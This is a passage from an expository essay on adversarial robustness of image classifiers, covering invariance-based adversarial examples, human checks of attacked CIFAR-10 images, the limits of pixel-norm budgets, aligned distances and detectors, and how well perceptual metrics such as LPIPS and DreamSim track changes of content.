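Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to what they call overly-robust features, which predict the label within a dataset and survive large perturbations but don't determine what the image shows. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This number should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8, since people write with thick and thin pens. Within MNIST, however, it is a fairly good predictor, and it remains one under changes of 0.4.

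They also built a small mathematical model of the effect. Strip it down to two numbers per input:

- x₁ is +½ or −½, and its sign is the true label.
- x₂ is +1 or −1. In the world at large it has almost nothing to do with the label, and its sign matches the label perhaps 50.5% of the time. Whoever assembles the dataset throws out odd cases, and in what remains the match rises to about 95%.

A classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 0.99 cannot rely on x₁, because an attacker can flip the sign of x₁ with a change just over 0.5. The classifier learns to rely on x₂ instead, which no permitted change can flip, and reaches a robust accuracy of about 95% on the dataset. But flipping x₁ changes the true label without changing the classifier's answer, so an attacker can make the classifier wrong on every input.

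MNIST fits this account fairly well. Its digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so the dataset has no halfway images to show that the rule is wrong. If the account is right, varying the training images in ways known to be harmless should help. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting the digits before perturbing them. The labels from networks trained this way matched people's labels more often, but at large limits these networks still did worse than an undefended network.

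The other obvious fix is to train on the changed digits. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) generated 500 such digits with Tramèr's algorithm and had ten people label them. The researchers tested each network on digits perturbed at 0.3 and on Tramèr's handmade digits.

An ordinary network classified none of the perturbed digits correctly and agreed with people on 80.0% of the handmade ones. Adversarial training raised the first figure to 88.9% but lowered the second to 57.9%. Adding the 500 changed digits afterwards lowered the first to 52.1% and raised the second to 67.0%. Training on both kinds of image at once worked better than adding the changed digits afterwards, with 79.0% and 71.0%.

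That is a better compromise, though the ordinary network's labels still match people's more often on the handmade digits. Training was also unstable, and the results cover only MNIST. The repair also needs people to label the changed images. When Rauter and colleagues used labels supplied by the algorithm instead, agreement on the handmade digits fell to 28.0% or lower.

### From digits to photographs

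Limits of 0.3 and 0.4 are roughly ten times the 8/255 (0.031) that RobustBench allows on CIFAR-10. A defender of pixel limits could fairly argue that MNIST researchers chose bad limits.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, used pixel limits closer to the usual range for photographs. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 images, choosing from ten classes. One group saw unaltered images. Another saw images altered to fool a network while staying easy for people to label. A third saw images altered by about the same amount, as measured by the norm, but designed to mislead people as well.

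| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ0, 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The figures are people's average accuracy against the original labels. A team member drew the misleading digits by hand. For the photographs, Sharif and colleagues used an ordinary attack, adjusted to raise the SSIM score for the second group and lower it for the third. SSIM is a formula that scores how similar two images look.

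The images in the last two columns are nearly the same distance from the originals, so the norm can't explain the difference between the two columns. The same limit allows perturbations that barely affect people's answers and others that make most of their answers wrong. The limit therefore doesn't prevent an attack from misleading people, though Sharif and colleagues note that this doesn't show that earlier attacks did.

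Low accuracy can mean that an image now shows something else or that people can't tell what it shows. The confidence ratings help distinguish these cases. On a five-point scale, people's confidence averaged 4.19 for the misleading digits, so they confidently saw other digits. Their confidence averaged about 3 for the misleading photographs and more than 4.3 for the originals. Many of the misleading photographs had probably become hard to recognize without changing class.

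These limits are still wider than the leaderboard's. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 is about three times 8/255, and an ℓ2 change of 6 is twelve times the 0.5 that RobustBench allows on CIFAR-10.

The changes in the examples on larger photographs exceed the usual limits by even more. Besides turning a goldfinch into a pineapple, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry, using an ℓ2 change of 22. Jacobsen and colleagues removed a tennis ball from a picture with a change of 23.2, while a barely visible perturbation of the same picture measured 24.3. The problem will arise wherever the object is small, because a small patch can cover it.

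But we can learn little from these edits about the usual ImageNet test, which lets each pixel value change by at most 4/255. If every value in a 224 by 224 colour photograph changes by that much, the ℓ2 size of the perturbation is about 6. Pasting in a strawberry needs more than three times that, and it changes individual pixels by far more than 4/255. The closest case that Tramèr and colleagues mention comes from Co and colleagues (2018), where a patterned perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and both are valid ImageNet classes.

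### What a standard attack does at the standard limit

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the leaderboard's setting. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, their best CIFAR-10 model classified 73.71% of the test images correctly and failed on the other 2,629. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of all these failures, choosing among the ten classes and marking each answer as low or high confidence. The three people then labelled the unattacked versions too.

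An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave it the original label, or if one judge did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. The invalid images made up 28% of the model's apparent failures and 7.3% of the whole test set.

For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. In the examples Bartoldson and colleagues print, the attack added features of birds, deer or dogs to the original picture. The other invalid images don't clearly show anything.

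Without the invalid images, the model correctly labels 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that the average person would correctly label 90.46% of all 10,000 attacked images. This assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right, which nobody checked. The estimate implies an average accuracy of about 64% on the 2,629 images that people saw.

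Some of those human errors would have happened without the attack. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and people also got some of the clean versions wrong, although each person did at least 21% worse on the attacked ones. It would be useful to know how many clean images fail the same validity rule, because the attack accounts only for the difference between that count and the count for attacked images.

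The rule can also err the other way. Suppose an attack makes an image look equally like a horse and a dog, and four judges each pick one of the two at random. At least two of them will pick the original label 69% of the time, and the image will count as valid. So 727 may undercount images that have become ambiguous. There were only three human raters, all from the team that built the model, so I would treat the figure as a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

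Bartoldson and colleagues had a separate reason to expect a ceiling on robust accuracy. They trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results. The curve levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect training data. This matches their human estimate, and they take each result as support for the other. The match is suggestive, but the curve is extrapolated a long way and the human estimate comes from a small panel. If the same 727 images were invalid for every model, a model that always agreed with people would score at most about 93%.

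The model they examined still holds the record for this setting. RobustBench ranked it first in April 2026, with 73.71%. MeanSparse, a modification of the same network, ranked second. It has the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but this falls to 73.10% under the strongest attack anyone has tried on it. In July 2026, Bunzel listed 98 models for this setting, the newest from 2024. The gap between first and tenth place in April was 6.4 percentage points, less than the 7.3% of test images that were invalid for the leader.

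This result is important enough for the leaderboard to be worth repeating with outside raters, and Bartoldson and colleagues put some of their images into an online quiz for that purpose. The closest thing to a repeat so far is informal. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, where the audience saw images attacked within 8/255, chose from a short list of classes, and agreed with the label the attacker was aiming for. This is a second observation of the effect, on a different kind of model, but a short list makes agreement easier and the audience was not a controlled sample.

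*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports a much larger study on a different question, whether people can tell that an image has been perturbed. Each of the 330 participants judged 50 bird photographs. They almost always missed changes of 1/255, spotted changes of 4/255 more often than not, and spotted changes of 8/255 more than 80% of the time.

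The detection rates count against calling these perturbations imperceptible. They don't show whether the perturbations changed the correct labels, because nobody asked the participants what bird they saw. The participants had also just seen examples of perturbed images and knew what to look for. Their photographs had 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so the detection rates may not apply to CIFAR-10.

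### Perturbations that change people's answers

Other researchers have tried to mislead people, or tested whether attacks on networks also mislead people, and Bartoldson and colleagues summarise this work. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) attacked ordinary networks and showed the resulting images to people briefly, which lowered people's accuracy. The perturbations generally did no harm when people had enough time. Sharif and colleagues add that the perturbations in that study were larger than those commonly used.

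Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found a stronger effect on high-resolution ImageNet photographs, using ℓ2 perturbations that researchers often describe as mostly unnoticeable. People were easier to mislead when the attacked network had been trained for robustness. Looking longer at such images may not help people find the right class. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) also report that subtle perturbations influence both human and machine perception. Guo and colleagues (2022) found that adversarial perturbations can disturb even individual neurons in the primate visual system.

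This complicates using people as the labelling oracle. Suppose someone glances at a perturbed image of a cat and says "dog", then looks again and says "cat". The first answer was a mistake, since it seems wrong to say that the content changed and then changed back. A hurried panel will record many such mistakes as changes of content. If people still say "dog" after looking for as long as they like, the label has changed. Bartoldson's raters worked at their own pace over several days, so haste doesn't explain their 727 images.

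The share of invalid images depends on the model under attack as well as on the limit. A perturbation that fools an undefended network usually looks like faint noise, because such a network is sensitive to patterns that people ignore. A robust network is unaffected by much of that noise, so to change its answer the attacker has to alter things that people also use, such as edges and textures.

The 28% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to weaker models. RobustBench lists an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and none under attack. If 28% of its failures were invalid, the attack would have destroyed the content of more than a quarter of the test set, which seems very unlikely. For ordinary networks, nearly all failures are probably real. The share of invalid failures grows as models become more robust, so it is highest at the top of the leaderboard.

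### Are small limits safe for most images?

The best argument for pixel limits is that the alarming results come from large limits. At a limit of 8/255, the attack on the best model produced invalid versions of about 7% of the test images. This suggests that the limit is safe for most images and that a smaller limit would be safer.

This is probably true of most images. It defends the score less well, because a robustness test counts failures, and more than a quarter of the best model's failures were invalid.

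The 7% also doesn't measure how often an attacker could change an image's content within the limit, because AutoAttack tries to change the model's answer, and nobody looked at the 7,371 images on which it failed. For some of them, a perturbation within 8/255 may make people see another class without changing the model's answer. The leaderboard would count such an invariance error as a success for the model. When Sharif and colleagues steered their attack towards misleading people, at about three times the limit, human accuracy fell from 79% to 36%. Nobody seems to have run the same steered attack at 8/255, although it would be inexpensive to do so.

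Lowering the limit also has drawbacks. Sharif and colleagues point out that if a limit is small enough to keep changes from misleading people, it may be too small for an attack to find the network's real mistakes. A lower limit would also exclude even more of the large, harmless changes that a good model should withstand. According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), it is still an open question whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to large ones that keep the label.

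Part of the difficulty is that the same limit applies to every image. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than others, so a limit that is safe for one pair is too loose for another. It is unknown how much this matters on other photographic benchmarks, and Bartoldson and colleagues leave the question to future work. Sharif and colleagues suggest giving each image its own limit. To set those limits at scale, a tester would need an automatic way to tell when a perturbation begins to change an image's content.

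## Can any distance between images track changes of content?

In the ℓ2 norm, a handwritten 1 turned into a 7 by an added bar is closer to the original than the same 1 on a slightly greyer background. The natural remedy is a distance that is small when the content is the same and large when it isn't. Tramèr and colleagues worked out what properties such a distance would need and how hard it would be to build.

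Let O(x) be the label that the labelling oracle gives to image x. A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for every image x and all images x₁ and x₂ with O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x),

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

In other words, any image is nearer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class. If x is a photo of a horse standing in snow, a close-up of a foal's head must be nearer to x than a photo of a deer standing in the same snow.

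Ordinary distance on a line is misaligned even for the very simple task in the earlier example, where an "image" is a single number and the correct label is 1 from zero upwards. From 0.01, the point −0.01 has the other label and is 0.02 away, while the point 1 has the same label and is 0.99 away. The same thing happens wherever two classes meet, because an image close to the border has members of the other class right beside it. No distance that varies smoothly with the pixel values can avoid this, so a distance can be misaligned and still be useful.

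### Why a misaligned distance fails at every limit

Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest perturbation that gives x a different valid label. Suppose that for the handwritten 1 this perturbation is the bar, at an ℓ2 size of 2.65. The brightened 1 lies further out, at 2.80. Moving outwards from the original, we meet a 7 first and then another 1. A tester can put the limit in front of both images, between them or beyond them:

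| ℓ2 limit | Images within it | A model that passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | neither | may misread the brightened 1 |
| 2.7 | the 7 | must call the 7 a "1", and may misread the brightened 1 |
| 2.9 | the 7 and the brightened 1 | must call the 7 a "1" |

A tight limit lets a model pass despite sensitivity errors, though a good model may not make them. A loose limit is worse, because a model must make an invariance error to pass. Switching to another distance changes the numbers in the table but doesn't solve the problem if some image of another class is still nearer than some image of the same class.

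### An aligned distance is a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues prove (Lemma 4) that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that agrees with the oracle on every image, because each can be built from the other.

An aligned distance for digits would give a perfect classifier with no training and only ten labelled images, one of each digit. The classifier would measure the distance from a new image x to each of the ten and return the label of the nearest. If x is a 3, the example of a 3 belongs to its class and the other nine do not, so the example of a 3 is the nearest by the definition of an aligned distance. The same argument works for every other digit, however sloppy the handwriting and whatever an attacker has done to the image.

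(This classifier never answers that an image has no valid label. Adding an example of static would fix that only if all unreadable images behave as one class, with static nearer to a blank square than to any digit.)

Conversely, a perfect classifier f can be used to define an aligned distance, which is 0 if f gives two images the same label and 1 if it doesn't. Since f is perfect, images of the same class are at distance 0 and images of different classes are at distance 1.

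An aligned distance is still possible under the lemma, since people classify digits very well and their judgments define one. The lemma excludes a general formula that tracks content without solving the classification task. *Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary* (2020) describes an approximate, learned counterpart, in which a model is trained only on pairs of examples marked as similar or dissimilar. The model scores a pair by the product f(x)·f(x'), which is positive when f puts both examples on the same side of zero. As the model improves on the pairs, it also improves on the two-class task, but it cannot learn from the pairs which side corresponds to which class.

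But the lemma concerns a distance that is right about every pair of images, which a robustness test doesn't need. A tester could set a separate limit for each image, judge only images close to a labelled one, show the judge the original, or give the judge much more computation than the model has.

### A separate limit for each image

Testers usually apply one limit to every image in a dataset. *SORA* (2026) uses 8/255, like earlier work, on all its datasets except a set of greyscale tissue images. For those it lowers the limit to 3/255, partly to avoid accidentally changing the true labels.

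Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, argue that any single limit on perturbation size is wrong for some images. A large limit can require two different labels for the same point where classes are close together, and a small one requires less robustness than is possible where they are far apart. They assign each image x a region containing all points that are closer to x than to anything in the other class. A classifier that labels every point by the nearest class gives the same label throughout each region without losing accuracy. They prove that no equally accurate classifier can be robust over a larger region around every image.

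How large would such regions be? Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distances they found are well above the limits that they list as typical:

| Dataset | Typical limit | Smallest distance to another class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 |
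| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 |

Yang and colleagues also proved that if all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every perturbation smaller than r. This classifier labels each image by the nearest class, which works because a perturbation smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from any other. They conclude that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on these datasets.

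On CIFAR-10 the gap is seven times the limit, but this doesn't show that the limit is safe, because the gap is measured only between images in the dataset. Replacing an image with the nearest photograph of another class changes its label, but a much smaller change may do so too, so the gap is only an upper bound on ε*(x). Yang and colleagues note that their measurements concern actual data and argue that closer pairs must be too rare to appear in the test sets, but an attacker makes such images on purpose.

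The bound can be far too loose on MNIST. Chowdhury and Urner proposed limiting the perturbation of each image to at most half the distance to the nearest example with another label. In the ℓ∞ norm, half that distance is at least 0.406 for every MNIST test digit, so the rule allows a limit of 0.4 for all of them. Yet at that limit, people read 88% of the handmade images as different digits. A smaller fraction would be safer, but the distances don't indicate which fraction to use.

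Other methods use the model to set each image's limit. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) adjusts the limit for each training image according to whether an attack on it succeeds. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) describes a related method, MMA, which uses the shortest perturbation that makes the model err. It reports that MMA did no better than standard adversarial training against strong attacks such as AutoAttack. Such limits would be circular in a test, because a model that wrongly changes its answer after a change of 0.01 would get a limit of 0.01.

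The image's contrast is a better guide. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) found that contrast is related to whether a label-changing perturbation exists within a given limit. This is plausible, since erasing a faint object takes a smaller change than erasing a bold one.

The lemma applies even if each image has its own perfect limit. The three limits in the first table all apply to one image, and none of them works. A limit just below ε*(x) would remove the invalid adversarial images, so every failure the test counted would be real, but the test would not cover larger harmless changes. Someone would also have to find ε*(x), which depends on the oracle.

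### Verdicts only near labelled images

The classifier in the lemma compares a new image with ten fixed examples, most of which look nothing like it. A tester only needs to compare images within ε of each other, because every altered image is that close to a labelled test image. A judge that is reliable only within ε does not give a perfect classifier, since a new photograph is rarely that close to a labelled one, so the proof does not apply to such a judge.

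Robustness needs a similar restriction. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that only a classifier that always gives the same answer could keep its answer unchanged within a fixed distance of every possible image. Researchers therefore require robustness only around images drawn from the data.

The judge's remaining work depends on what the tester wants to know. Grading a finished attack takes one verdict per altered image. Showing that a limit is safe for an image, or that a model makes no invariance errors within that limit, takes a verdict on the whole neighbourhood. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) distinguishes these two kinds of question. A local membership query returns the correct label of one input near a training example, while a local equivalence query checks whether the model matches the true labels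 everywhere near that example.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* shows that a manageable number of membership queries cannot, in general, replace an equivalence query. Suppose exactly one input has the label 1 and all others have the label 0. Membership queries, which check one input at a time, will almost certainly miss it. On a black-and-white 28 by 28 grid, there are about 80 million ways to flip just three pixels. Real classes are less extreme, but a thousand correct verdicts on random perturbations are still little evidence about the worst perturbation, which testers have to search for deliberately.

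A judge could in principle replace an explicit distance. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) studies learners that are not given a definition of the allowed perturbations and can learn about them only through some form of access. Its example is the set of images that the human eye cannot tell apart. Such learners don't need a formula, but somebody or something must still supply the information.

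### Showing the judge the original

The tested model receives only the altered image, while a judge can also receive the original and its label. A judge that is right about every such pair is still as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because each of the ten comparisons in the lemma's proof already includes a clean image with a known label.

The judge has the advantage when the original is also close to the altered image, because it only has to decide whether a particular change removed the horse, rather than recognise a horse from scratch. If no perturbation within the limit changes the content, a judge that always answers "unchanged" is always right, while the model still has to withstand every perturbation. Judging becomes difficult again for images whose content does change within the limit, because the judge has to determine where the class ends, and the size of the pixel changes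 isn't enough to determine that.

A judge without the original faces a harder problem, and there is a theorem about how hard it is.

### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying them

Some defences don't try to label every attacked image correctly. They add a detector, which may reject an image instead of labelling it. A detector is robust on an image x at limit ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε, either gives the original label or rejects the image. This looks much easier than robust classification. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector that is robust at ε can build a classifier that is robust at ε/2. Given an altered image x̂, the classifier works as follows:

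1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search within ε/2 of x̂ for any image that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.

Suppose the attacker has moved the original x by at most ε/2, producing x̂. The search can always succeed, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. If the search finds another image instead, that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector rejects any image that close to x if the classifier mislabels it, so the classifier's answer is correct.

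The halving is easy to see on a line with one clean image at 0 and a clean image of another class at 1. A detector that accepts only these two points is safe against every move shorter than 1. A classifier must also label the points in between, so the best it can do is switch labels at ½, which makes it safe only against moves shorter than ½. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

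Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any image within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. Unlike the first construction, this one can lose clean accuracy, because it also rejects clean images near a class boundary.

Neither construction needs extra training data, but both require a very large amount of computation. The search in step 2 is a hard optimisation problem when the detector is a neural network, so nobody would use the classifier in practice. Tramèr uses it to check whether published claims about detectors are plausible. For 12 of 14 detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 limit of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier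 reached 30%. Such claims arose mainly because most of the detectors had been tested only against attacks that did not adapt to them.

Another detector was claimed to be robust on MNIST at an ℓ2 limit of 8.9. That limit is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often swap in a clean image of a different digit.

Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, a detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% for perturbations of up to 8/255, and a classifier had 39% for perturbations of up to 4/255.

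The theorem applies to a judge of content that takes only the altered image as input and either outputs a label for its content or abstains. If such a judge is reliable within distance ε, a slow classifier exists that is reliable within ε/2. We should therefore be suspicious of claims that a simple judge of this kind withstands attacks that defeat the best classifiers.

The theorem does not apply to a judge that needs the original image, because step 2 runs the detector on images for which nobody has an original. The proof also assumes that the original label stays correct everywhere within ε. If the content changes, a correct judge returns the new label, and the search may find it. The theorem therefore constrains judges only where the label stays correct, and it does not establish how hard it is to recognise a real change of content. The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle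 inequality. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not obey it.

Extra information can loosen the constraint even when it does not include the original image. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lets the defender see all the altered test images, without labels, before choosing a classifier. If some classifier is robust up to 2ε, the theory covers attacks of up to ε for a defender who must label every image and up to 3ε for one who may also reject images. However, the method may find no classifier that meets the guarantee's conditions. A practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier the paper cites, though the paper's score does not penalise rejecting an altered image.

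### A judge with more computation

A judge runs offline and could take minutes on an image that the model labels in milliseconds. Lemma 4 still applies, since a slow perfect judge gives a perfect but slow classifier. But the extra time makes the equivalence less discouraging, because the failure of every fast classifier so far would not show that a slow judge must fail too.

It is unclear how much the extra computation would improve accuracy. Tramèr suspects that the problem is a shortage of data. Adversarially trained networks can label every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack but fail on new images, and for one artificial task, robustness provably needs more data however much computation is available. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data, and argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

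*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some generative tasks, where one input can have many valid answers, a defence that keeps computing after it sees the input is stronger than any fixed model. An earlier version, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), found that detecting bad inputs and answering them correctly are equivalent for classification but not for generation. Whether an altered picture still shows a horse is a classification question, so neither separation applies to it.

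Gluch and colleagues proved that every learnable classification task has either a defence of size S that holds against all attackers smaller than roughly √S, or an attack of size S that fools all defenders smaller than roughly √S. Even in the first case, a judge that uses a trillion operations would be safe only against attackers that use about a million, and an attack on a modern network uses far more than that. Human vision remains the best evidence that a reliable judge can exist. Tramèr notes that if people are robust to small perturbations of natural images, then some efficient process achieves that robustness.

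## Do learned similarity measures track changes of content?

A distance that agreed with the labelling oracle about every pair of images would amount to a perfect classifier. Learned similarity measures are designed to do less. They compare the activations that two images produce in a network pretrained on a large set of images. Many are then fitted to human judgments of how alike images look, which makes them perceptual metrics. A robustness test needs to measure whether two images show the same thing, which is slightly different from how alike they look.

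### How LPIPS compares two images

The best-known perceptual metric is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built it from ordinary image classifiers. Such a network works in layers, and at each position in the image every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. LPIPS runs both images through the network and computes

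d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_p ‖w_l ⊙ (ŷ_l,p − ŷ⁰_l,p)‖²

Here l runs over the layers and p over the N_l positions in each layer. The vector ŷ_l,p holds the activations for image x at that position, rescaled to length 1, and ŷ⁰_l,p is the same for x₀. The formula subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies each entry by a weight from w_l, and adds up the squares. It then averages over positions and sums over layers.

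Suppose a layer has only two activations per position, (3, 4) for one image and (4, 3) for the other, which rescale to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With both weights set to 1, this position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the second image had produced (6, 8) instead, it would also have rescaled to (0.6, 0.8) and the contribution would be zero, because rescaling keeps the pattern of activations but discards their overall strength.

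The weights come from human choices. Viewers saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and had to pick the version closer to the original, which took about three seconds. The resulting dataset, BAPPS, holds 484,000 of these choices, covering blur, noise, colour shifts, warping and the flaws that image-processing networks introduce.

A measure's score on BAPPS is the average share of people whose choices it matches, so random guessing would score 50%. Plain ℓ2 distance scores 63.2% and the older SSIM formula 63.1%. Distances from three classification networks, before any fitting to human choices, score between 67.0% and 68.9%. People agree with one another 73.9% of the time, but a measure can score higher than that. If 80% of viewers choose the same version, a measure that also picks it scores 80%, while two randomly chosen viewers would agree only 68% of the time.

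Networks trained without labels did about as well as the classifiers, but networks with random weights barely improved on the old formulas. Zhang, Isola and colleagues take this as a sign that perceptual similarity is a by-product of learning to predict important structure in the world.

None of this tested changes of content. The team chose small patches partly to limit the influence of a picture's meaning. They also doubted that similarity is a single quantity, asking, for example, whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle.

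### Distances between embeddings

LPIPS compares images position by position, so moving an object changes the result. Newer measures compare embeddings instead. An embedding is one list of numbers by which a network represents a whole image. CLIP is a network trained on captioned pictures, so that a picture's embedding lies close to the embedding of its caption. DINO learns from pictures alone. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, write φ(x) for the embedding of x and define

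sim(x₁, x₂) = φ(x₁)·φ(x₂) / (‖φ(x₁)‖ ‖φ(x₂)‖) and d(x₁, x₂) = √(1 − sim(x₁, x₂)).

The first quantity is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. It is 0.96 for the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), so the distance is 0.2.

DreamSim joins the embeddings of two CLIP networks and one DINO network, all three tuned to fit human similarity judgments from NIGHTS, a dataset of computer-generated images. NIGHTS contains 20,019 triplets, each with a reference and two variants, according to *DiffSim* (2024). *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) describes DreamSim's purpose as bridging low-level measures such as LPIPS and high-level ones such as CLIP by capturing differences in layout, pose and content.

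Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues measured agreement with people on both collections:

| Measure | NIGHTS | BAPPS |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, retrained to resist attacks | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 68.2% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 71.5% |
| CLIP after adversarial training | 92.3% | 74.1% |
| DINO after adversarial training | 90.9% | 74.4% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 73.1% |

CLIP and DINO agree with people on about nine in ten choices in the NIGHTS dataset without having trained on any of them. Adversarial training increases this agreement for both models, which is unusual because it normally lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The team thinks this training suppresses features that carry no meaning and leaves those that do. They also note that robust networks, like people, rely more on shape than on texture.

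A metric that scores high on NIGHTS is also useful when pixels differ but content doesn't. Two crops from one photograph of gravel share almost no pixel values, yet they look like the same gravel. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared 10,000 pairs of such crops with pairs in which one crop was an imitation made by a generator. Of DreamSim, LPIPS and DISTS, DreamSim most consistently gave the genuine pairs the smallest distance. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) reports that LPIPS and SSIM are sensitive to slight shifts in viewpoint when they are used to evaluate software that renders a scene from a new angle, although users of this software care mainly about which objects are present and where they are.

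### Looking alike and meaning the same

The variants in NIGHTS differ in pose, perspective, object colour, object shape and the number of items. Changing any of these makes two pictures look less alike, so fitting DreamSim to the choices gives such changes a larger distance. But many of them don't change the label. For example, most people would probably say that a photograph of a red hatchback looks closer to one of a red hatchback of another make, parked in the same spot, than to one of the same car painted blue. A system that identifies makes of car should nevertheless give the blue car the same label as the original, and the other red car a different one. Turning the car to face the other way also makes the picture look different without changing the make.

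LPIPS can also underrate small edits that change an image's content. The seven-pixel bar that turns a handwritten 1 into a 7 affects LPIPS mainly at the positions around the bar, and averaging over all positions dilutes the effect. Tilting the 1 leaves the digit the same but changes activations along the whole stroke. The LPIPS weights were fitted to people's choices between blurred and noisy patches, which doesn't specifically train the measure to give the bar more weight.

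Training a network to match people's judgements of which images look alike can make it worse at sorting them by content. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues tested this on real photographs, sorting them into safe, pornographic and borderline by giving each the category of its nearest neighbour among 1,500 labelled examples. This is the same classifier that an aligned distance would make perfect, but with more examples per class. Further training on NIGHTS raised one adversarially trained CLIP network's agreement with people about which images look alike from 90.6% to 95.3%. But the share of safe pictures it sorted correctly fell from 88.6% to 78.4%, and the share of pornographic ones fell from 92.2% to 85.0%. The same training made an ordinary DINO network less accurate on safe pictures but more accurate on pornographic ones.

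### Pairs with nearly identical embeddings

Embeddings can also miss differences that people notice at once. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search of ImageNet and a collection of web images for "CLIP-blind pairs", defined as pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, a later version of DINO. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of about 0.22 as defined above.

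The researchers inspected such pairs and wrote 300 questions about 150 of them, for example whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly. The differences fell into nine groups: orientation, the presence of a specific feature, an object's state, the number of objects, their relative position, colour, physical structure, text and viewpoint.

A second test compared ten CLIP models to see whether bigger or newer ones avoid the problem. For each group, the models had to match the two images in each of 15 pairs with their captions. Independent guesses would get both right a quarter of the time. The best model averaged 39.3%, and the largest, with about five billion parameters, averaged 33.3%. Larger models trained on more data improved only on colour and on an object's state. No model got more than 4 of the 15 orientation pairs right (26.7%) or more than 6 of the 15 counting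 pairs (40%). With so few pairs per group, differences between individual models mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain the weakness across all ten.

Some of this insensitivity is useful for classifying animals, because a dog is a dog whichever way it faces, but it would make a measure unsuitable for a system that counts people in a car or reads road signs. A measure that suits one task may therefore be useless for another, even with the same pictures.

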